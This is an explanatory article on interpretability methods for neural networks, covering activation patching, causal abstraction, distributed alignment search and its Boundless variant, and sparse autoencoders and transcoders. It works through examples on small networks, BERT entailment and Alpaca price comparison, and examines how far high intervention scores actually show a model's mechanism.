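# Finding circuits in learned rotations and feature dictionaries instead of neurons and attention heads

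## Circuits, patching and the choice of coordinates

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could write the computation down as an algorithm. They mainly study circuits. A network is a graph of units, each computing its value from the values of other units, and a circuit is a subgraph that accounts for most of one particular behaviour. Researchers first described circuits using units built into the network's design, such as neurons and attention heads. Many now use units that are themselves learned by training, and it is not obvious what researchers can conclude about the network from a circuit made of these units.

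*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the workflow behind most early circuit studies. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a number that measures it, then decide how finely to divide the network. They overwrite the values on one connection at a time and discard the connections that barely affect the measurement. The paper automates this last step. One test behaviour came from GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The automated method kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

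The choice of how to divide the network is easy to overlook. Engineers define attention heads, layers and neurons in the code, but the quantities a trained network computes may not correspond to these parts.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The running value of this vector is called the residual stream, and in GPT-2 Small it has 768 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

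Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. A head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes the weighted sum of their residual streams, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream.

The MLP block works on one token at a time. Leaving out constant terms, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

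n = g(W_in x)
MLP(x) = W_out n

Here x is the residual stream, W_in expands it into a longer vector, and g is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. The entries of n are the neurons, of which GPT-2 Small has 3,072 per layer. W_out, the down-projection, compresses the neurons back to 768 numbers, which the block adds to the stream. Many newer models replace W_in with two matrices, a gate and an up-projection (*Which the Eye Fears*, 2026), but still have a single down-projection. In both designs, neurons can affect the rest of the network only through the down-projection.

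### Swapping values between two runs

In the basic experiment, a network runs on one input while part of its internal state is taken from a run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a simple case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, such as the neurons of one MLP layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with that component overwritten by the stored values. If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

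This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The Colosseum prompt is the base input and the Eiffel Tower prompt is the source input. Some researchers instead set the component to zero or to its average, but the network may never reach such a state in ordinary use. Swapped-in values come from a real input, but there may be no input that produces them together with the base input's values everywhere else.

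A swap need not replace the whole component. To swap along a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, one measures how far each activation extends along v and moves the base by the difference:

new activation = base + (p_source − p_base) v

where p is the projection of an activation on v. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

### Hypothesised algorithms and how to score them

Swapping a component shows that it matters, but gives much less information about what it computes. Testing what it computes requires a hypothesis. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy task in which the network receives two inputs, each true or false, and must answer true only if both are true. The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in a variable V1 and the second in V2, then outputs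 "V1 and V2". V1 and V2 are causal variables, which are intermediate quantities that a researcher can change. If some part of the network plays the role of V1, then copying that part from source to base should affect the network's answer in the same way that copying V1 affects the algorithm's. The researcher can calculate the algorithm's answer in advance because the algorithm is fully known.

This comparison is based on causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in general form in *Causal Abstraction*. Roughly, an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if every intervention on the matched parts of the network has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the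 output that the algorithm predicts. If base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task.

The toy network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues built for this task has two hidden units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and with rounded weights,

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

and the network answers true when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Suppose that h1 plays the role of V1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying V1 makes the algorithm answer true. Copying h1 gives the network 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base, a total of 1.54, and it answers false. Of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source this is the only failure, so IIA is 15/16, or 94%. That sounds better than it is: a network that always answered false would score 12/16.

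Now change the coordinates. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) by 20 degrees gives

y1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2
y2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2

and a little algebra shows that y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. Swapping y1 in place of h1 gives the predicted answer for all sixteen pairs. The variable V1 was in the network from the start, lying at a slant across the two units.

### Why neurons may be the wrong units

Each hidden unit in the toy network depends on both inputs. Real networks show the same pattern on a larger scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A single concept also often corresponds to a direction that mixes many neurons.

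The right rotation removes a slant, but the other cause, superposition, is harder to undo. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features of its input in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

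No rotation can turn five directions in a plane into five perpendicular axes, so the features interfere with each other. With directions 72 degrees apart, a feature that is fully active also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. This is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. A space with many dimensions can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A language model could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, and if it does, some neurons must help represent several features.

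One reason to analyse a model in terms of neurons is that the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and may lead training to align features with them. The residual stream has no such axes. If we rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, the model would compute exactly the same function, so there is no particular reason to expect the stream's 5th or 500th entry to mean anything.

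### Three kinds of coordinates

The native basis is the set of coordinates a network comes with: individual neurons, attention heads and layers.

A rotated basis keeps the number of dimensions but replaces the axes with new perpendicular ones, each mixing many neurons. An orthogonal matrix R turns an activation h into y = Rh, and its transpose recovers h exactly. To intervene, one rotates the activation, replaces a few entries of y with those from the source run, and rotates back. Distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, trains R so that these swaps produce the outputs the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, states that the method assumes each causal variable occupies its own flat subspace of the activations and that the subspaces of different variables are perpendicular.

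A dictionary basis drops the limit on the number of axes. It is a long list of feature directions, many more than there are dimensions, with only a few active on any one input. The usual way to learn such a list is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing and instead rebuilds an activation vector x from a few active features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

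ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of the encoder W_enc determines how strongly the feature fires, and the matching column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the total amount of feature activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

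A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. Its input x is what goes into an MLP layer, and it learns to predict what comes out:

‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

So an SAE describes the state of the network at one point, while a transcoder stands in for a step of its computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted the second because of a difficulty in tracing circuits through MLP layers. An SAE feature before the layer influences an SAE feature after it by way of thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the influence changes from input to input. Between two transcoder features in different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier one to the later one is a product:

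(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the first factor depends on the input, because the second depends only on the weights. These dictionaries can be very large, and the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

Dictionaries differ from rotations in two ways that affect how far one can trust a swap. A rotation is exactly reversible, whereas an SAE or transcoder always leaves some error, so a circuit of dictionary features is a circuit in an approximation of the network. However, dictionaries are trained without a hypothesised algorithm. Their features are already fixed when a researcher selects the ones relevant to a particular causal variable, for instance by training a mask of on/off gates, so there is less opportunity to fit the coordinates to the hypothesis being tested.

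The case for abandoning neurons as units of analysis has recently weakened. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, such features made up 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The remaining features varied more between transcoder training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP layers with only their most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. This changed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

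Transcoders did do better than neurons on fine-grained concepts. On a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons also look cleaner at their highest activations than across their full range. Still, anyone who claims that a circuit needs learned coordinates now has to show that those coordinates beat a well-prepared set of neurons, which was not the usual standard in 2023 or 2024.

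### Changes that a matrix ignores

One piece of linear algebra matters a great deal for interpreting swaps. Take a miniature down-projection from three neurons to two outputs:

W = [1 1 0]
  [0 0 1]

The matrix W maps activations (a, b, c) to the output (a + b, c). Raising the first neuron and lowering the second by the same amount does not change the output. The direction (1, −1, 0) and its multiples form the null space of W, the set of changes that W sends to zero. The row space consists of all combinations of the rows of W, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and is perpendicular to the null space. Every activation vector is the sum of a part from each space. For example, (3, 1, 2) is (2, 2, 2) from the row space plus (1, −1, 0) from the null space, and the row-space part alone gives the full output, (4, 2).

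A real down-projection has a large null space. In GPT-2 Small, it maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect downstream. Activations can still vary with the input along those dimensions.

In the miniature example, let the base activation be (3, 1, 2) and the source activation be (5, −1, 2). Both give the output (4, 2), so copying the whole state from source to base changes nothing. But copying only the first neuron gives the activation (5, 1, 2), whose output is (6, 2). The partial swap changes the output even though the full swap does not, and the result is an output that neither input gives.

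### Finding a mechanism or making one

When a swap in learned coordinates changes the output just as a hypothesised algorithm predicts, the researcher may have found the network's mechanism or made a new one. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how the model will reach its answer on the next input without intervention. A high IIA cannot by itself distinguish the two possibilities if training selected the coordinates for their effect on the output.

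Geiger and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in *Causal Abstraction*. They argue that knowing where a network stores a variable makes it possible to control the network, but that being able to control it does not reveal where the variable is stored. For instance, adding a fixed vector to the activations can steer a model by pushing it into states that no input produces, perhaps along a direction that has the same value on every input. They note that an interchange intervention on such a direction would do nothing, because it would replace the value with an identical one. This is a safeguard when the swap covers that direction alone. But Makelov and colleagues showed that it can fail for a learned direction that combines a part that differs between inputs but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but ordinarily hardly varies.

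## An equality task in a small network: learning a rotation with distributed alignment search

In the two-unit network, the weights show which rotation recovers the two variables. Most networks have hundreds of dimensions or more at each site and a nonlinear function in every layer, so nobody can read the right rotation off their weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that also trains neural networks.

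### The procedure

The researcher starts with a trained network and an algorithm that both solve the task, and freezes them. Two choices remain to be made by hand: a site in the network, such as the neurons of one layer, and the number k of rotated coordinates that each causal variable gets. Starting from an arbitrary rotation R, DAS then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base input and a source input. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the causal variable took its value from the source.
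2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations at the site, h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both by R, replace k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and multiply by the transpose of R to return to neurons.
4. Let the network finish its run on the base from this altered activation.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer from step 1, and adjust R to make that answer slightly more probable.

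Let M be a diagonal matrix with ones at the k swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. Step 3 is then

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − M) R h_b + M R h_s]

The first term keeps the base's values outside the swapped coordinates, and the second supplies the source's values inside them. If the algorithm has two causal variables, each gets its own block of k coordinates and can take its value from its own source input. Training minimises

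loss(R) = − Σ log P(algorithm's answer | base input, h_new)

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source. IIA itself would not work as a training target. It stays constant until some answer flips, whereas the probability of the right answer responds to any small turn of R. The gradient passes back through the frozen layers above the site, but only R changes.

R must stay orthogonal throughout training so that it rotates the activations without stretching them. Geiger and colleagues note that other invertible functions could replace it and might suit variables that do not lie in a linear subspace, but they leave those to later work.

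The full matrix R is more than the swap needs. If the k swapped directions are the rows of a smaller matrix U, the same operation has a compact form, which *ReFT* (2024) gives as

h_new = h_b + Uᵀ(U h_s − U h_b)

For two directions in a 512-dimensional space, U has 1,024 entries, against 262,144 for R. When k is 1, U is a single vector d of length 1, and the formula becomes

h_new = h_b + d(d · (h_s − h_b))

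This is the same swap along one direction as in the previous section, except that training now chooses the direction. Researchers still usually choose the size k by trial and error, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a manual search over k as part of standard DAS.

### The two-unit network at every angle

The AND network is small enough to follow the search by hand. Its hidden weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and its output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive value means true. For the pair on which the neuron swap failed, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm answers true after the swap. The network's states are:

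| State | (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20, false |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08, true |
| Base with the first neuron swapped | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26, false |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate swapped | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08, true |

In the last row, rotating by −20 degrees turns the base state into (0, 1) and the source state into (1, 1). Replacing the base state's first coordinate with the source state's changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28).

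DAS would have to discover the angle. In two dimensions the direction d depends on a single number θ, its angle from the first neuron's axis. For this pair of inputs, the one-direction formula gives

output(θ) = cos(θ − 20°)(cos θ + sin θ) − 1.20

This is −0.26 at 0 degrees, as in the neuron swap, and 0.08 at 20 degrees. But it peaks at 0.15 at 32.5 degrees, so training on this pair alone would rotate the direction well past the true one. Other pairs counteract this. With base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), V1 is true in both inputs, so the swap should leave the answer true. At 32.5 degrees, the swap lowers the output to −0.22 and the answer becomes false.

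Over all sixteen pairs, any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100%. So a perfect score narrows the direction only to that range, even though the test includes every input the network can receive.

### Hierarchical equality

The main experiment in Geiger and colleagues' paper uses a task from developmental and cognitive psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, AABB and ABCD are true, while ABCC and BBCD are false. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects are equal, does the same for the last two, and tests whether the results agree.

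Geiger's tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, gives an example of a swap on this task with base BBCD and source ABCC. Copying the first equality variable from the source changes it from true to false. The second variable is already false in the base, so the two now agree and the algorithm answers true. Both inputs give false on their own, so a swap that only copied the source's answer would give the wrong output.

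The network had three layers of 16 neurons each, or 32 in a second version, and received each object as a list of random numbers. It solved the task perfectly, even on objects that weren't in its training data. Many algorithms give the same answers, so we cannot tell from its accuracy which one it uses. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested two alternatives to the obvious algorithm. One has a variable for the first equality only and leaves the rest to the final step. The other stores only the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons in the final step. For each hypothesis, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples, with several values of k.

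The table gives the best IIA in each layer over all the sizes they tried. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First equality only, DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
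| Both equalities, nearest neuron-aligned version of the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, a rotation separates the two equality variables perfectly. DAS found no such rotation in the later layers, but the information may still be there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed more flexible maps than rotations in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, and the difference between layers disappeared.

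The comparison with neurons is less decisive than it looks, because the best set of neurons may well score above 0.73. Geiger and colleagues got that score by finding the largest entry of the learned matrix, pairing that neuron with that rotated coordinate, crossing out both, and repeating until every coordinate had its own neuron. This beat their "brute-force" search, which tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, 32 of them in the case they timed. A search of every set of neurons could not have scored lower. But there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and trying them all at the speed they measured would take some 19 years.

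The DAS scores have a different limitation, because gradient descent can miss a good rotation. In the 16-neuron network, with eight coordinates per variable, DAS scored 1.00 for both equalities but only 0.90 for the first equality alone. Yet the test for both equalities includes swaps of the first one alone. If the two scores come from the same trained network, the rotation that scored 1.00 would also have scored close to 1.00 on the narrower hypothesis, and the search for the first equality alone failed to find it. An IIA from DAS is therefore a lower bound on the best rotation's IIA, and a middling score is weak evidence against a hypothesis.

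### Looking inside a variable

A perfect IIA does not establish what the swapped coordinates contain. They might hold the truth value of "the first two objects are equal", or they might hold the two objects themselves, which a later layer compares. To distinguish these possibilities, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation learned for the first equality variable and trained another on top of it, looking for a subspace half the size of the original that held the identity of the first object. This second search applies DAS only within the subspace that the first search found. If the rows of U are the directions of the original subspace, the second search can use only directions given by the rows of VU, where V is a new matrix with orthonormal rows.

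For the equality network, this search scored 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network encodes an abstract equality relation instead of merely storing its inputs. The score is unsurprising, since a search over the entire first layer had scored no higher than 0.52 for the first object's identity. The conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, as another network in Geiger's tutorial shows.

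Geiger set the weights of that network by hand. Calling the four objects a, b, c and d, its first layer computes

max(a − b, 0), max(b − a, 0), max(c − d, 0), max(d − c, 0)

With two numbers per object, this takes eight neurons. The first four are all zero exactly when the first two objects are equal, and the other four do the same for the second pair. Swapping either group gave the algorithm's answer in all 2,048 test cases, without any rotation. But these neurons hold the difference between two objects rather than a truth value, and a later layer can compute from that difference whether the objects are equal.

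The trained network might do something similar in rotated coordinates. Storing true or false takes only one coordinate, but in the 16-neuron network one coordinate per variable gave an IIA of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. The increase could mean that the network stores more than true or false, or that the search is easier with more coordinates. Either way, the second test counts against the network storing identities, but it may still store differences.

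### Entailment in BERT

The same test gave a very different result on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) had introduced a dataset for this task called MoNLI, with 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. Someone in a taxi is in a car, so the sentence with "taxi" entails the one with "car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment. People who are not playing instruments are not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first noun entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain "not", and it reverses the relation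 between the nouns when "not" is present.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts had already looked for the noun variable in a fine-tuned BERT by swapping whole vectors. They chose one location out of 36 and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. The model followed the algorithm consistently only within certain subsets of the data, the largest of which had 98 examples. One explanation they offered was that whole vectors are too coarse a unit.

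DAS could look for something finer. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it made no errors on the task, then applied DAS to the vector of a marker token at the start of the input. BERT's final classification depends on that token's vector in the last layer. The vector has 768 dimensions. At layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 rotated coordinates for the noun relation and 256 for negation. The nearest assignment of whole neurons scored 0.51. (The brute-force scores that the paper lists for BERT match those for the equality network in all nine places, which looks like a copying error.)

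Taken alone, the score of 1.00 suggests that BERT computes whether one noun entails the other and stores the result at layer 9. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the noun-relation subspace for the identity of a single word, and the second rotation scored 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the supposed entailment variable was a "data structure" containing the identities of the two words.

A subspace that holds two word identities could pass a test for entailment. If it holds both nouns and later layers compute their relation, swapping the subspace replaces both nouns with the source's, so the later layers compute the source's relation. The output changes just as it would if a finished entailment variable had been swapped. More generally, if a variable V is a function of a and b, swapping a and b together has the same effect on the answer as swapping V.

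A high IIA for V is evidence that the subspace contains enough information to determine V and that the later computation can use it. But it gives little evidence about whether the network has computed V by that point, which anyone working out the steps of a circuit needs to know. To find out, a researcher has to search separately for the variables V is computed from, and can only search for the ones they have thought of.

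The evidence for word identities may have a separate weakness. Geiger and colleagues chose source words that were either broader or narrower than the noun in the base premise, so that the swapped word still gave a valid example. But a word like "instrument" is broader than most of the nouns it could appear with, in both the source and the base, so a swap that moved only the entailment relation would often produce the answer predicted for a swap of word identity. Counting the pairs on which the two predictions differ, and scoring them separately, would show how much this matters.

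### Scores on training data

All the DAS scores above are the best of three training runs, and Geiger and colleagues computed them on the data used to train the rotation. This is probably harmless for the equality network, because choosing an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional layer means fitting 64 free parameters to 640,000 examples. For BERT, choosing 256 dimensions out of 768 means fitting 131,072 free parameters, and the search for the noun relation used about 10,000 examples, so a rotation could fit quirks of the training pairs. The paper's appendix also plots accuracy on unseen pairs, and for BERT those curves are better evidence than the scores in the main table.

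Three runs also may not be enough to find the best rotation. At layer 9, a search over the whole vector for 128 coordinates that hold word identity reached 0.93. A search restricted to the entailment subspace found 128 coordinates that scored 0.98, which the wider search could also have found. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one hypothesis is better than another.

DAS selects directions for their effect on the output, and more data or more runs would not change that. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise IIA on an untrained network with a very large hidden layer. *ReFT* uses the ability of such directions to change the output to adapt language models to new tasks. It replaces the source term U h_s in the swap formula with a trained function of the base activation, and needs 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, a standard method of parameter-efficient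 fine-tuning.

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) measured how much this power inflates the scores. They trained single directions on 29 grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in the Pythia family of language models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, swapping along a DAS direction shifted the log odds towards the source's answer by 10.74 on average. Directions from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a variable off the activations, shifted them by 3.66. They then gave each method a control task with an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs, and adjusted its score for its performance on that task. After the adjustment, DAS scored 3.34 and the probes 4.24, and the probes scored higher in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

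## Price comparison in Alpaca: learning how large the subspace is

Geiger and colleagues chose the subspace size by trial and error, which is manageable for a small network. In a large language model, the researcher must choose a layer, a token and a size k, and plain DAS needs a separate training run for each combination. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 by training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions. Alpaca has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Training one rotation takes about an hour and a half on an A100 GPU, so trying every size at a single layer and token would take more than eight months.

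The rotation matrix is also large, with 16.8 million entries for one token in Alpaca, and the number grows with the square of the model's width. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculate that Bloom, a 176-billion-parameter model with a width of 14,336, would need 205 million entries. Rotating ten Alpaca tokens together would take about 1.7 billion, more than they could train on an A100. Keeping the matrix orthogonal requires more memory, because the software library PyTorch builds it as the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative), and this calculation holds several copies of the matrix in memory (*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2025).

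### Boundaries that training can move

Wu and colleagues' method, Boundless DAS, learns the subspace size during training. A hard cut-off between swapped and unswapped coordinates gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because moving it slightly has no effect until it passes a coordinate. Boundless DAS therefore uses a soft mask. If a variable's block runs from boundary a to boundary b, coordinate i gets the weight

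m_i = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

These weights replace the ones and zeros on the diagonal of M in the plain DAS swap, so each rotated coordinate becomes a mixture of base and source. Training adjusts R and the boundaries together, with the same kind of loss as plain DAS.

The temperature β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. Suppose a is 0 and b is 200. At a temperature of 50, coordinates 100, 200 and 300 have weights of 0.78, 0.49 and 0.12, so even coordinates well outside the block influence which way the boundary moves. At 0.1, coordinates 199 and 201 have weights of 1.00 and 0.00. Wu and colleagues then round the mask to ones and zeros before measuring IIA.

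One training run now replaces a separate run for each subspace size, but researchers still have to search over layers and tokens. A later method, HyperDAS, also learns which token to use. Wu and colleagues' experiments took about two weeks on 16 A100s. If the GPUs ran continuously, that is about 5,400 GPU-hours, enough to train about 3,600 rotations.

The learned subspace is not necessarily the smallest that would work, because the loss given in the paper does not penalise size. Successful runs on Alpaca settled on 5–10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates, for a true-or-false variable. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) reports a more extreme case from a task about names, where Boundless DAS used 46.87% of the dimensions at a site where plain DAS had used 20 dimensions. A size penalty is easy to add. For example, *Language Models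 use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a method that keeps a fixed set of directions, trains only a mask over them, and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the mask.

### Four ways to check a price

Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price, and asked it to say yes if the price lay between them and no otherwise. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

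Four candidate algorithms would solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for each across all layers and tokens tested, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Candidate | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
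| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Unlike the scores for BERT and the equality network, these come from 1,000 examples that were not in the training data.

Some swaps test the boundary variables quite strictly. For example, a base might have bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, while the source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The right answer to both prompts is no. If the left-boundary variable takes its value from the source, it becomes true. The algorithm then answers yes, because 1.50 is also below the base's upper bound of 7.50. A subspace that held the price and the lower bound would probably fail this test, because later layers would compare 9.50 with the base's upper bound and answer no. But a subspace that held only the difference between the price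 and the lower bound would also pass, as with the equality network.

Wu and colleagues searched every fifth layer from 0 to 30, at each token from just before the price to the end of the prompt. At layer 10 on token 75, one or two tokens after the price, the IIA for both boundaries was 0.83, against 0.53 with a random rotation. Scores fell sharply on tokens 76 to 79, then rose again on the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca does the boundary checks around token 75 and copies the results to the last token before answering. The scores fit this explanation, but the researchers did not block the copying to see whether the answer changed.

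The mid-point and bracket candidates failed, with middling scores spread across many locations. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the bounds come before the tokens that Wu and colleagues searched. Alpaca could compute the mid-point on those earlier tokens, and later tokens could retrieve it through attention. The bracket candidate can't fail everywhere, since swapping the early states of all the bracket's tokens would swap the bracket. Its score shows only that the search found no single later token where both bounds could be swapped together. The success of the boundary checks is better evidence against the mid-point algorithm, which doesn't use those checks.

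### Errors and middling scores

None of the four candidates can explain why Alpaca gets 15% of the prompts wrong. When Wu and colleagues tested both boundaries only on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, IIA rose slightly, to 0.88. On prompts that it gets wrong, IIA was 0.71. They compare this with a task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. But zero is too low a baseline. There are only two possible answers, so whenever a swap should reverse the right answer, the algorithm predicts the wrong answer that Alpaca already gives. A swap with no effect would match the algorithm in about half of the pairs. An IIA of 0.71 is therefore better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

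A hypothesised algorithm can also account for a model's mistakes. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. On close comparisons of metric lengths, the exact difference in length explained 2% of the variance in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, one of Alibaba's open models. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. Swapping subspaces aligned with such cues shifted the models' answers in the expected direction.

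A middling IIA may also mean that the algorithm is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C". At one location, a subspace that DAS had aligned with the final answer reached an IIA of about 0.78. They linked two inputs if swaps between them worked in both directions, then looked for groups in which nearly all the inputs were linked to each other. In the main group, "A and B" was almost always false, so the final answer was almost always the same as C. A subspace that tracked only C could therefore be mistaken for one that tracked the answer on those inputs.

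### Changed prompts and an untrained model

Wu and colleagues also tested whether their rotations still worked when the prompt changed. A rotation trained for the left boundary on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. For both boundaries together, starting the prompt with an irrelevant sentence such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" lowered the best IIA from 0.86 to 0.83.

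They then asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The best IIA was again 0.83, but scores on the last token fell in the top few layers. The coordinates swapped there probably encode the specific word Alpaca is about to output, whereas those in earlier layers work for either pair of words.

Boundless DAS can find subspaces that control the output even in an untrained network. On the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights, its IIA ranged from 0 to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. It also found subspaces that made the network output "dog" and "give". The rotation that Wu and colleagues carried over to the changed prompts scored 0% on all of them, and also 0% on a second random network. These tests therefore rule out this kind of accidental control, but not a direction that reliably controls a trained model's answer without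 being part of its usual computation.

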